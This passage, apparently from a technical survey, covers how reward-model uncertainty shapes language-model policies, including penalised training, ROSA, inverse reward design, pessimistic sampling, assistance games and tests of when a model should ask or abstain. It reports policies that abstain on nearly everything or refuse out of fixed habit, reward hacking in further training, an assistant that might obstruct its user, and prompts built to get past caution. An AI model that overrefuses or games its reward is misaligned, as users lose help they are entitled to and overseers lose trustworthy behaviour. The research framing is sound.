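The difference matters when new information arrives. If a user makes clear that the reason for Model 5's low score on A doesn't apply, A is worth 4 and should overtake B, while the dull response should stay where it was. Penalised training gives the policy no reason to treat A and the dull response differently.

On prompts like those in training, the policy's caution is still useful because it favours B without needing the ensemble. But the policy can't flag uncertainty, since a low probability can mean either that a response is poor or that its value is uncertain. Asking a question gains nothing either, because the penalised scores are fixed and any answer to it therefore has a value of zero. On a new kind of prompt, nothing computes a variance, so any caution has to come from how the network generalises.

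### Whether a network can generalise caution

The argument so far treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for each prompt, but a network shares its parameters across prompts. If the responses that the penalty discourages share a recognisable feature, such as precise claims about obscure people, training may make the network avoid that feature on all prompts, including those that no reward model ever scored.

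Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found good evidence that something like this can happen. They used PPO to train two versions of Llama 2 7B on trivia and multiple-choice questions. Both versions earned 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. They tested both policies on new questions, measuring unfamiliarity by how poorly the pretrained model did on them. As the questions became less familiar, the policy penalized for abstaining increasingly guessed, while the other increasingly abstained.

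The researchers' explanation is that a network struggles to learn the right answers to unfamiliar training questions, so it learns whichever response does best on those questions on average. It then falls back on that response when a new question looks unfamiliar. A supervised experiment supports this. When the researchers labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels at random, familiarity did not affect how often the model gave that answer.

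Another experiment, by Kang and colleagues, used something closer to a penalised reward. They trained a reward model whose unfamiliar training examples mostly had low scores, so it tended to give low scores to claims it could not assess. As with a penalised score, a low score could mean that a claim was either false or doubtful. They then used this model to train a policy that wrote biographies and plot summaries. On new subjects, 80 percent of the claims in the plot summaries were true, compared with 54 percent after training on a standard reward model. For biographies, the figures were 64 and 53 percent. The gain came from fewer false claims, and the answers became vaguer as the subjects became more obscure.

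A policy can therefore stay cautious after the reward model is removed. But the new subjects came from the same collections as the training ones, and the policy and the reward model started from the same pretrained network. The same inputs were unfamiliar to both, so the policy could use unfamiliarity as a cue that its reward would be low. There may be no such cue when the uncertainty is about people's preferences. Suppose the five reward models disagree about A because few comparisons covered jokes in replies to complaints. Jokes and complaints are both common in pretraining text, so nothing about A would be unfamiliar to the policy. The gap is in the record of people's judgments, which the policy cannot access.

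The training method also affects what a network does by default on unfamiliar inputs. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), compares image classifiers trained to predict the reward for each option with classifiers trained to predict the best option. The reward was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. As images became less like the training data, the outputs of both kinds drifted towards the constant output that best fit the training data. For a reward predictor with ten classes, that constant is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the reward predictors abstained more often. The classifiers that predicted the best option almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the best option for a training image.

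A policy trained on penalised rewards resembles the second kind of network in that it learns which response to give, but not what each response is worth. If a plain, safe response was rarely the best choice during training, the policy may not give it on unfamiliar prompts. Outputs also failed to drift toward the constant when images were altered to fool the network, and ended up further from it than outputs for ordinary images. Prompts designed to get past a model's caution might be a similar case.

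Caution can also transfer to new inputs while barely tracking uncertainty. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a model trained on problems with checkable answers, using several penalties for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 2.34, the model would have broken even before training by answering every problem. The table shows how the trained models behaved on 500 held-out problems.

| Penalty, relative to break-even | Share of held-out problems on which the model abstained |
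|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8 | 3% |
| 1.25 | 11% of those it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, 1% of the rest |
| 4 | At least 99% (both runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Accuracy rises during training, but the model stops answering unless accuracy becomes high enough, soon enough, for answering to bring more reward on average than abstaining. Whether this happened in time determined how cautious the model was on new problems. Only the run with a penalty of 1.25 clearly distinguished harder problems from easier ones, and it still answered most of the harder ones.

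A model may have a signal of doubt that does not affect its choices. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models of the time almost never abstained when told the penalty for a wrong answer, even where abstaining every time would have scored higher. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models stated their confidence, but at high penalties their decisions to answer or abstain often did not match it. Telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference. Evidence that a policy can detect unfamiliar inputs would therefore not be enough to show that it uses this information when choosing actions.

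The agents of Mohammedalamen and colleagues became cautious on unfamiliar images, but the algorithm still had the ensemble when it computed their policies for those images. It also had the ensemble in a driving simulation where obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training and then also on the road. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while policies computed without caution almost always drove at full speed. Some networks in the ensemble predicted a low reward for hitting an obstacle on the road, as in a ditch, and the algorithm could still use those predictions.

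No published experiment appears to train a policy on an uncertainty-penalised reward and then measure whether it asks questions or abstains more often on new kinds of input. Studies of these penalties usually measure other outcomes; *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a 13-billion-parameter reward model to score the trained policy's answers to 500 held-out prompts. Singha measured reward hacking, as well as safety violations when the human ratings contained 10 to 30 percent noise. A policy could do well on all of these measures without signalling doubt.

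### Training on a distribution of reward functions

Penalised training loses information because it reduces the five scores to one before updating the policy. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the candidate reward functions separate during training, so that the policy's randomness can reflect how probable each function is. Their method is called ROSA, for Randomized Objectives, Set Actions. Its main version maximises

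E[max{R(x, y₁), …, R(x, yₙ)}],

where the average is over reward functions R drawn from the developers' belief and over n responses drawn independently from the policy. Only the best response in the set counts under each reward function. With n = 1, the objective is the mean reward again.

In each update, ROSA credits a response with the amount by which the highest score would fall without it. If the policy writes A and B, Models 1 to 4 give A an average credit of 1.95, and Model 5 gives B a credit of 2.8. Weighting these by the models' probabilities gives 1.56 for A and 0.56 for B. If the policy writes A twice, neither copy gets any credit, because removing one leaves the highest score unchanged. The push towards A therefore weakens as A becomes common, and B keeps some probability. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change the credit, so the models don't need to share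 a zero point.

The theory is simplest with one-hot rewards, where each reward function gives 1 to a single correct response and 0 to everything else. If function i has probability αᵢ and the policy gives its correct response probability pᵢ, the objective is

Σ αᵢ · [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Suppose Models 1 to 4 reward only A and Model 5 rewards only B. Let p be the probability of A. For sets of size n, setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.2pⁿ⁻¹, so p is 0.8 for sets of two and 2/3 for sets of three.

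| Responses per set | Probability of A | Chance that the set contains the correct response | Chance that a single response is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 84% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 91% | 60% |
| 8 | 0.55 | 99.7% | 53% |

At n = 2, the policy's probabilities match the belief exactly, but only when there are two options. With three reward functions of probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sets of two give choice probabilities of 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03. As the sets grow, the choice probabilities approach equality, whatever the belief.

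GX-Chen and colleagues also prove a more general theorem for m equally probable one-hot reward functions. It applies when a set of responses is scored so that each further success under the same function adds something, but less than the one before. An optimal policy then gives each of the m correct responses probability 1/m, because a first success under one function adds more than a second success under another. The theorem doesn't cover scoring a set by its maximum reward, since a second success then adds nothing, but a separate proof shows that this rule has the same optimum for every n above 1.

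In experiments, ROSA spread the model's choices as intended. One experiment used two exactly opposite reward functions, so the mean reward was always zero. The model learned nothing from ordinary training, but with ROSA it learned to produce both kinds of answer. Another experiment trained Gemma 2 2B on mathematics problems using four reward functions, each of which rewarded correct answers of a different length. Ordinary training led mostly to answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. With ROSA, the model produced answers of all four lengths with the same overall accuracy.

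Another experiment comes closer to reward uncertainty. Each problem had eight judges, of which six, three or one had the right answer, and the training algorithm had no information about which. ROSA did better than training on the mean, and better than two pessimistic baselines, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. The minimum could not have worked, because at least two judges always rejected the correct answer, so its minimum was 0, the same as every other answer's. With three correct judges, the correct answer has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so subtracting the standard deviation gives it −0.11, which is lower than the 0 for an answer that all eight judges reject. This comparison gives little evidence about penalties on graded scores from reward models that are mostly right.

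ROSA policies also solved more problems on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems outside their training data, when a problem counted as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. This measure favours varied answers.

### Whether spreading out choices is caution

ROSA scores a set of responses as if someone who knows the true reward will pick the best one. If a person does choose between drafts, variety helps. With the original scores of the running example, offering one A and one B is worth 3.56, the same as asking which model is right before answering. But ROSA draws its responses independently, and its optimal policy for sets of two writes A 74 percent of the time. It therefore often writes the same response twice, and the set is worth only 3.15.

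A user who receives a single response gets no benefit from the variety. The average reward is 2.74, compared with 3 for always choosing A. If Model 5 is right, the user still gets A 74 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent under the penalised policy. The problem is worse when the stakes are higher. If Model 5 scored A at −100, giving users single responses from a ROSA policy trained with sets of eight would be reckless. A would be far worse than B on average, but the policy would still write A 41 percent of the time, because almost every set would also contain a B.

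The policy's randomness preserves some evidence of reward-model disagreement that penalised training loses. Developers could sample several responses to a prompt and take a mixture of A and B as a sign that the reward models disagreed. But a policy may also vary its answers when several are known to be good, so the sign is ambiguous. On new kinds of prompt, the sign depends on how the policy generalises, just as a penalised policy's behaviour does.

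### Whether caution survives further training

Developers often continue training a model after its first round of preference training. Suppose the penalised policy becomes the reference policy for a second round, which uses the mean reward and the same β. The scores from the two rounds add up to 1 + 3 = 4 for A and 1.99 + 2 = 3.99 for B. The probability of A rises from 0.27 to 0.50, so one ordinary round of training removes the preference for B.

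Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training makes later reward hacking worse. Here, conservative training means using a high β in direct preference optimization to keep the policy close to its reference, rather than penalizing uncertainty. They trained Qwen3-14B with β at 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using scores from three smaller reward models. To measure the damage, they divided the reward models' score and true accuracy by their starting values, then added up how far the score exceeded accuracy during the second stage. The totals rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

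The paper's explanation is that a high β reduces the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. The policy then produces a narrow range of responses on which the reward models disagree, and further training exploits the disagreement. But the three policies had nearly equal entropies before the second stage, about 0.81 to 0.82. During that stage, the most conservative policy gained a little entropy, while the least conservative one lost some. The paper's proposition also has entropy falling as β rises, but the derivation given with it has entropy rising. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, which gives that part of the explanation some support.

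The main result is weak evidence too. Three unrelated numbers have a one in six chance of falling in increasing order. The KL penalty in the second stage also scaled with β, so the versions differed in more than their earlier training. The measure of damage includes only moments when the gap was positive, but the gap was negative for most of training and reached about −3 million in the least conservative version. A figure that large probably comes from dividing by a starting value close to zero. A better test would use the same second-stage penalty for every version, more values of β and several runs at each.

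## Keeping reward uncertainty available at run time

A system can use reward uncertainty after deployment instead of relying only on what training left in its weights. It can plan against a stored set of reward functions, infer the user's goal from what the user has done so far, or hand a decision to someone else when an uncertainty score is high. All three methods take extra computing, either in training or each time the system acts, and they fail in different ways when the uncertainty estimate is wrong.

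### Treating a written reward as evidence

A stored set of reward functions is most useful when a system meets something its designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer writes a reward function that works well on the training map, which has no lava. When the robot later meets lava, the written reward gives the lava an arbitrary value. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants on maps like the training map, not as a definition of it.

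The reward for a path is w·φ, where φ counts features of the path, such as squares of grass, and w gives each feature a weight. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, and φ̃ the average feature counts when the robot follows w̃ on the training map. The designer is more likely to write w̃ if the resulting behaviour is good under the true weights w. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(κ w·φ̃) / Z(w).

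Here κ measures how reliably the designer picks a good reward, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. No path on the training map touches lava, so the lava count is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both exp(κ w·φ̃) and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about the lava weight stays the same as the prior, while its beliefs about the grass and dirt weights become more precise.

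Z(w) takes a lot of computation because each possible reward requires solving a new planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by either sampling a limited number of alternative rewards or pretending that the designer supplied κ demonstrations of the behaviour φ̃. The second approximation lets them use existing methods for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

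A robot that plans for expected reward uses only the mean of the posterior, so keeping the full posterior doesn't change its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw reward weights from the posterior and choose the path with the best worst-case reward across those samples. Suppose the possible values of a lava square are −10, 0 and 10, all equally likely. A robot that maximises expected reward treats lava as worth 0 and takes any shortcut across it, while one that plans for the worst case treats it as −10 and goes around.

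The planner can find one worst reward function for the whole path or a separate one for each step. The per-step version is more cautious, and in the tests of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues it avoided lava much more reliably. They suggest this is because it needs only one sampled function with a low value for each kind of terrain, whereas the whole-path version needs a single function that gives low values to all the bad terrain at once. The agents of Mohammedalamen and colleagues, which also recomputed their policies for new inputs, were similarly more cautious when each image was optimised separately.

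Worst-case planning also needs a baseline, for the same reason variance penalties do. In the running example, measuring scores relative to B gives A a worst case of −2.8 and B a score of 0, so the planner chooses B. Measuring relative to A gives B a worst case of −2.1 and A a score of 0, so the planner chooses A. The planner chooses the baseline unless another option beats it under every sampled reward function.

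Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot tends to stay put when it is unsure. If it is the average feature counts from training, the robot falls back on familiar behaviour. The third baseline adjusts for how much reward is available on the map under each reward function. The training counts worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

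### The Lavaland tests

These tests used a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The tests measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In two simple versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. One version introduced lava, with its own indicator, only at test time. The other gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava. The training map gave the cautious robot no way to tell which sensor the designer cared about, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised. It reliably avoided lava in both versions.

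Two harder versions had no indicator for lava. Each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the reward was a linear function of the raw numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples, and the cautious robot still avoided lava. In the other, the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and every method did worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot could consider any uncertainty.

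The robot would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava, since both are new to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that telling them apart will require asking the designer. The method also assumes that some linear reward function comes close to the true one. Its inference involves solving planning problems, which is slow in complex environments.

### When a run-time penalty lowers performance

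Caution at run time can also make a system much worse at its task. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms from pairwise comparisons. Their method keeps ensembles of models for the reward, the effects of actions and long-term value. During training, the planner adds a bonus for uncertainty about all three, which encourages the robot to explore. In an extra experiment, they turned the bonus into a penalty at test time.

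| Task | Success with standard evaluation | Success with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee button | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Faucet open | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| Sweep into | 36.4% | 6.4% |
| Drawer open | 77.7% | 30.8% |

Nabail and colleagues suggest that their uncertainty estimate is useful for exploration but not a reliable measure of risk. An ensemble's members can make different predictions about an action because few training runs included it, even if the action is harmless and necessary for the task.

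The experiment gives weaker evidence about reward uncertainty alone, because the penalty combined it with uncertainty about the other two models. The standard evaluation also used the learned policy, while the penalty acted through the planner, and no run used the planner without a bonus or penalty. Success rates varied widely between runs, and the tasks had no rare disasters for caution to prevent. Even so, developers should not assume that an uncertainty estimate that helped as a bonus in training will also help as a penalty at deployment. They need to test the penalty at several strengths, including zero, with the same planner.

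### Choosing cautiously among sampled responses

A language model cannot plan over every possible text, but it can write several responses and let a stored reward model help choose one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how this goes wrong when the reward model is imperfect. Let ε be the typical size of its errors on the reference policy's responses. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n sampling can fall short of a good comparison policy by as much as

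R·C/n + ε√n,

where R is the largest possible reward and C measures how rare the comparison policy's responses are under the reference policy. More samples make it likelier that a good response is among them, but also that one with a badly inflated score is. The second effect eventually dominates.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, gives each response the probability

π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − c)/β),

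where c makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's probability rises in a straight line with its score, whereas under the usual KL penalty it rises exponentially. Suppose one response in a thousand gets a mistaken score of 10, every other response scores 0, and β = 1. The optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the mistaken response 96 percent of the time. Best-of-n picks it 63 percent of the time with 1,000 samples and almost always with 10,000. Inference-time pessimism gives it 1.1 percent of the time. The protection depends on β, though. At β = 0.01, the formula puts all the probability on the mistaken response.

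To sample from this distribution, the system first draws a batch of responses to estimate c. It then draws more responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier in the formula. In the example, this second stage needs about 11 draws on average, while sampling from the KL-penalised policy in the same way would need about 960.

Huang and colleagues prove that with β near ε/√C, the shortfall is at most about ε√C, and that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples grows. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of the pessimistic method rose and levelled off. Developers usually don't know ε or C, so they still have to tune β.

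This method uses one reward model and treats distance from the reference policy as a sign of possible error, so it cannot detect whether other reward models would disagree. In the running example, A and B are equally common under the reference policy. With mean scores of 3 and 2 and β = 1, the method chooses A about 73 percent of the time, however widely the five models differ on A. Developers who have an ensemble can replace the mean scores with lower confidence bounds, so that the method penalizes disputed responses as well as rare ones.

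*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets developers set a tolerated rate of harm directly. The method starts from a policy already known to be safe and a record of which of its actions broke a constraint. It limits how much more probable any action can be under the deployed policy than under the safe one. It searches from strict limits to loose ones, using the record to estimate the risk at each. Developers can then change the tolerance without retraining either policy. The guarantee applies to the average rate of violations and assumes that the environment does not change. It also requires people to recognise and record violations, so it cannot cover harms that nobody labelled.

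### Treating the goal as hidden

A policy can also track uncertainty through its memory of an interaction. The underlying theory uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that determines the outcome. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that limited training data turns even a fully visible task into a POMDP, because many environments fit the data and the agent doesn't know which one it will face.

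In an epistemic POMDP, each episode takes place in one environment drawn from the agent's posterior. The environment stays fixed throughout the episode, and the agent isn't told which one it is. If the prior is right, a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return at test time. An environment includes its reward function, so uncertainty about what a user wants is a special case of uncertainty about the environment.

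In one example, an agent guesses the label of an image until it is right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. Standard reinforcement learning produced an agent that always gave the same answer to the same image, so when it was wrong on a new image, it repeated the mistake indefinitely. The best policy remembers which labels were wrong and tries the most likely one left. If two possible labels have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, this policy makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. A policy without memory does best by choosing labels at random, with chances proportional to the square roots of their probabilities. It then picks the likelier label two-thirds of the time and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

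Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the best policy may take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments. Asking a clarifying question is one such action. An agent that knew which of the five reward models was right would skip the question and give the better response. Training on tasks with a single known reward therefore teaches a policy not to ask clarifying questions.

LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and combines them. It beat ordinary PPO on new levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. However, four samples are a crude approximation to the posterior, and the uncertainty in these games was mostly about unfamiliar levels rather than what people wanted.

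### A policy that infers the goal as it acts

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a policy can learn to infer a person's goal. It studies an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at first. The assistant helps the person build a house in a simplified Minecraft world, but only the person can see the plan. There are over 10^400 possible houses. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and a mistake loses 1.

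The AssistanceZero network takes the history of both players' actions as input. It predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, estimates future reward and proposes an action of its own. During training, a search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations, and the network learns to propose the actions that the search selects. The search averages reward over the predicted houses, so it maximises mean reward under its current belief. The search is not risk-averse, but its belief changes as the person builds.

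Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 episodes with a simulated person.

| Assistant | Actions the person took | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best tuned version | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search at run time | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO failed much as the policies that learned to abstain from everything did. Early in training, most of its building actions were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best tuned version received reward only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could teach an assistant to get in the person's way so that it can do the work itself.

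Turning off the search at run time left the result unchanged at 27.3 percent. The trained network therefore made the useful inferences itself, and developers did not need to keep a planner or a separate reward model running. The network did need its recurrent layers, which store information from earlier steps. In a separate comparison, removing them cut the assistant's share from 25.2 percent to −0.6 percent, meaning that its mistakes slightly outweighed its help, even though the network could still see who had last changed each block.

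Familiarity with houses was also not enough to make an assistant effective. Working with a more realistic simulated person, an assistant trained first to imitate human builders and then to imitate an expert human assistant built 2.9 percent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26.0 percent.

In a study, 16 people each built the same house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also took significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

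None of these tests covers goals outside the training distribution. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses, as did the houses in the human study. If someone wanted a bridge, the network might mistake the first blocks for the wall of a house and keep adding to it. Corrections might eventually fix this, but the network was not trained on bridges. The simulated people were based on recordings of only five players, so an unusual way of building could also mislead the network.

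Developers could apply this approach to a reward ensemble by drawing one reward model at the start of each training conversation and hiding it from the policy. A simulated user would reply as that model implies, and the policy would earn that model's reward. In the running example, the policy would learn that a question about tone separates Model 5 from the others. Unlike training on the mean or on a penalised score, this method lets the policy's later choices depend on which model is right. Laidlaw and colleagues propose something similar for language models, with a written task description as the hidden goal and a second language model as the judge.

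### A gate that hands over decisions

A gate is easier to add to an existing system. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) pair a cheap language model with a more expensive one. The cheap model proposes each action, and the system computes an uncertainty score from the proposal's token probabilities. If the score is above a threshold, the expensive model chooses the action instead. They set the threshold using 100 practice episodes, aiming for about five handovers per episode.

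On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a cheap model alone succeeded 68.3 percent of the time. Handing over the roughly 15 percent of steps selected by the uncertainty score to GPT-5.2 raised this to 80.8 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for GPT-5.2 alone. The whole test cost $16.25 this way and $45.21 with GPT-5.2 making every decision. But handing over steps at random gave a 77.0 percent success rate, so most of the improvement came from using the better model for some steps, and the uncertainty score added about 4 points.

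The score was only moderately good at finding mistakes. It was higher for a wrong step than for a correct one about 68 percent of the time. On ALFWorld, most handovers came late in an episode, after the cheap model had gone wrong, which would be too late if an early action could not be undone. Piatrashyn and colleagues also note that handovers change the situations the cheap model faces later, so a threshold set on runs where it works alone does not give exactly the intended number of handovers.

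More importantly, this score measures doubt about which action to take, not about what the user wants. In the running example, a policy trained on the mean reward with β = 0.1 chooses A more than 99.9 percent of the time. Its score would be very low and the gate would stay closed, although one of the five reward models rates A below zero. A policy choosing between two equally good wordings would have a high score even though the choice doesn't matter. A larger model also may not know the user's preferences any better.

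A gate needs a different input to respond to reward uncertainty. It could use how much the stored reward models vary in the reward gap they assign between the proposed response and a fallback, or it could use the value of asking a question, which is 0.56 in the example. It can also use confidence reports if training based them on people's judgments. The gate should then hand over to someone who can resolve the uncertainty, usually the user.

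### Choosing between the designs

The table compares what each design requires when the system acts, and what happens if its uncertainty estimate is wrong.

| Design | Extra work and delay | If uncertainty is underestimated | If uncertainty is overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning against stored reward functions | High: every plan needs a score under each function | The system pursues a harmful plan that looks safe | It avoids useful new options or does nothing |
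| Cautious choice among samples | Moderate: several responses to write and score | Inflated scores win, as in best-of-n | Responses stay close to the reference policy |
| Policy that reads the history | Low at run time, but training needs simulated users | It pursues the wrong goal until someone corrects it | It waits or asks too often |
| Gate | Low for most steps, but long if a person must answer | The ordinary policy acts unchecked | Handovers cause delay and people may stop reading them |

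Planning can take a lot of computation. The UBP2 planner tests 512 action sequences in each of six rounds and looks at least seven steps ahead, so it simulates at least 21,500 steps before each action. AssistanceZero used only 20 simulations per action at run time, which an ordinary graphics card could do in real time, and it did equally well without any simulations. A model can generate sampled responses in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the total computation.

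Planning against stored reward functions makes the most sense when decisions are infrequent and hard to reverse, and a reasonable fallback exists. A policy that uses the interaction history is better suited to long interactions where the user keeps revealing what they want. It gains little on a single prompt when it can't ask questions, because it gets no further evidence. A gate works well when most decisions are routine and someone can answer before the action is due.

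Developers can combine these designs. An assistant could infer ordinary preferences from the conversation, while a gate checks irreversible actions against the stored reward models. The two checks are only partly independent if the simulated users in training came from the same reward models, because both would then miss the same harms.

Stored reward models are also easier to correct. If all five models turn out to overrate lists, developers can collect new comparisons, update the models and change the system's behaviour the same day. A policy that learned to infer goals stores its assumptions about what users might want in its weights, so correcting them requires training the policy further.

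## Testing a deployed policy for sensitivity to reward uncertainty

An assistant that asks questions or declines tasks may not be responding to reward uncertainty. It may have learned to refuse a certain kind of request, or to ask whenever a prompt contains a word such as "maybe". Its output probabilities can't distinguish these cases, because training that penalises reward uncertainty makes both bad responses and responses with uncertain rewards unlikely. Developers have to change the uncertainty, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes.

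### Matched cases with the same mean reward

The table shows three versions of the running example. In each one, A has a mean reward of 3 and B has a mean reward of 2. The agent must choose A or B, but for a penalty of 0.2 it can first ask which model is right.

| Version | Scores for A | Scores for B | Variance of A | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
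| Models disagree, but not about the choice | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Models disagree about the choice | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 4 | 0.56 |

A risk-neutral agent should ask only in the last version. The second version adds a constant to each model's scores from the first, so every model still prefers A by 1 point and no answer would change the choice. An agent that asks in the last two versions is reacting to variance whether or not it affects the choice, and an agent that asks in all three is asking regardless of the scores. If the agent could also abstain for a payoff of 0, the second version would no longer be a clean control, because abstaining would beat both responses under Model 5.

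If the system uses stored reward models at run time, developers can change the scores directly while keeping the prompt fixed. A policy that runs from its weights alone doesn't receive scores, so developers have to vary the prompts instead. They can score sampled responses to many prompts with an ensemble of reward models, then pair prompts that match in length, topic, difficulty and mean reward but differ in how much the models disagree about which response is better. People should judge a sample of the pairs, since a badly calibrated ensemble may disagree where people have no real doubt.

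The number of cases needed depends on how large a change the developers want to detect. Suppose the policy asks in 10 percent of cases where the models agree and 20 percent of cases where they disagree about the choice. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² = 196 cases.

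Telling a 10 percent rate of asking from a 15 percent rate takes nearly 700 cases per group. Analysing the cases as pairs can reduce that number. About 76 pairs are enough if the policy always asks in the other half of a pair when it asks in the "agree" half. Sampling 20 prompts ten times each does not give 200 independent cases, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other.

### Changing the cost, the answer and the setting

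A higher ask rate under disagreement is still compatible with several false explanations. Each of the following tests removes at least one of them.

| Test | Expected result | False explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Add disagreement about the choice, same mean | More asking or abstaining | A fixed habit of refusing, or a reaction to low mean reward |
| Add disagreement that does not affect the choice | No change | Timidity about anything disputed |
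| Reword the prompt, same facts | No change | A reaction to surface wording |
| Raise the cost of asking | Less asking, with the least useful questions dropped first | Asking as a routine |
| Supply the answer | The policy picks the response that the answer favours, and proceeds | General timidity, or questions asked for show |
| Repeat on unfamiliar inputs, with and without disagreement | More asking only with disagreement | Memorised prompt types, or a reaction to novelty |

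When developers raise the penalty for asking questions, the order in which the model drops questions is more informative than how many it drops. A model told that the user is busy may ask less because it is following instructions, without weighing the benefit of a question against the penalty. In the running example, a risk-neutral agent should stop asking once the penalty exceeds 0.56, while an agent that subtracts half the variance of its whole plan should continue up to 1.18.

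The cost must also be the only thing that changes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. In this model, giving an agent more work that does not depend on the missing information can make it ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits.

In the answer test, developers should give the policy each possible answer to the same question. In the example, the policy should choose A when told that Model 5 is wrong and B when told that it is right. A policy that chooses B both times is merely cautious, and one that asks again has not used the answer. A policy that training has pushed into always abstaining also fails, since it would abstain after either answer.

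The unfamiliar test inputs need to include cases where the reward models agree and cases where they disagree. A policy that follows the unfamiliarity rule of Plaut and colleagues would ask about both, so it would fail this test.

### A benchmark of when to act

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, apply matched cases to decisions with exact answers. Under their rule, an agent should act if at least one action is acceptable under every preference or objective that the request allows. If each preference or objective has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, the agent should ask. If no action satisfies the constraints, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

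In one example, four residents rank four apartments, and the group wants the apartment that is best for its worst-off resident. With complete rankings, Apartment 1 is best, since nobody ranks it below third. One version of the task hides whether the first resident prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 3. Apartment 1 is best either way, so the agent should act. The matched version hides whether that resident prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 2. This comparison determines which of the two is best, so the agent should ask. Both versions hide one of the same resident's comparisons, so an agent that asks whenever information is missing gets the first version wrong.

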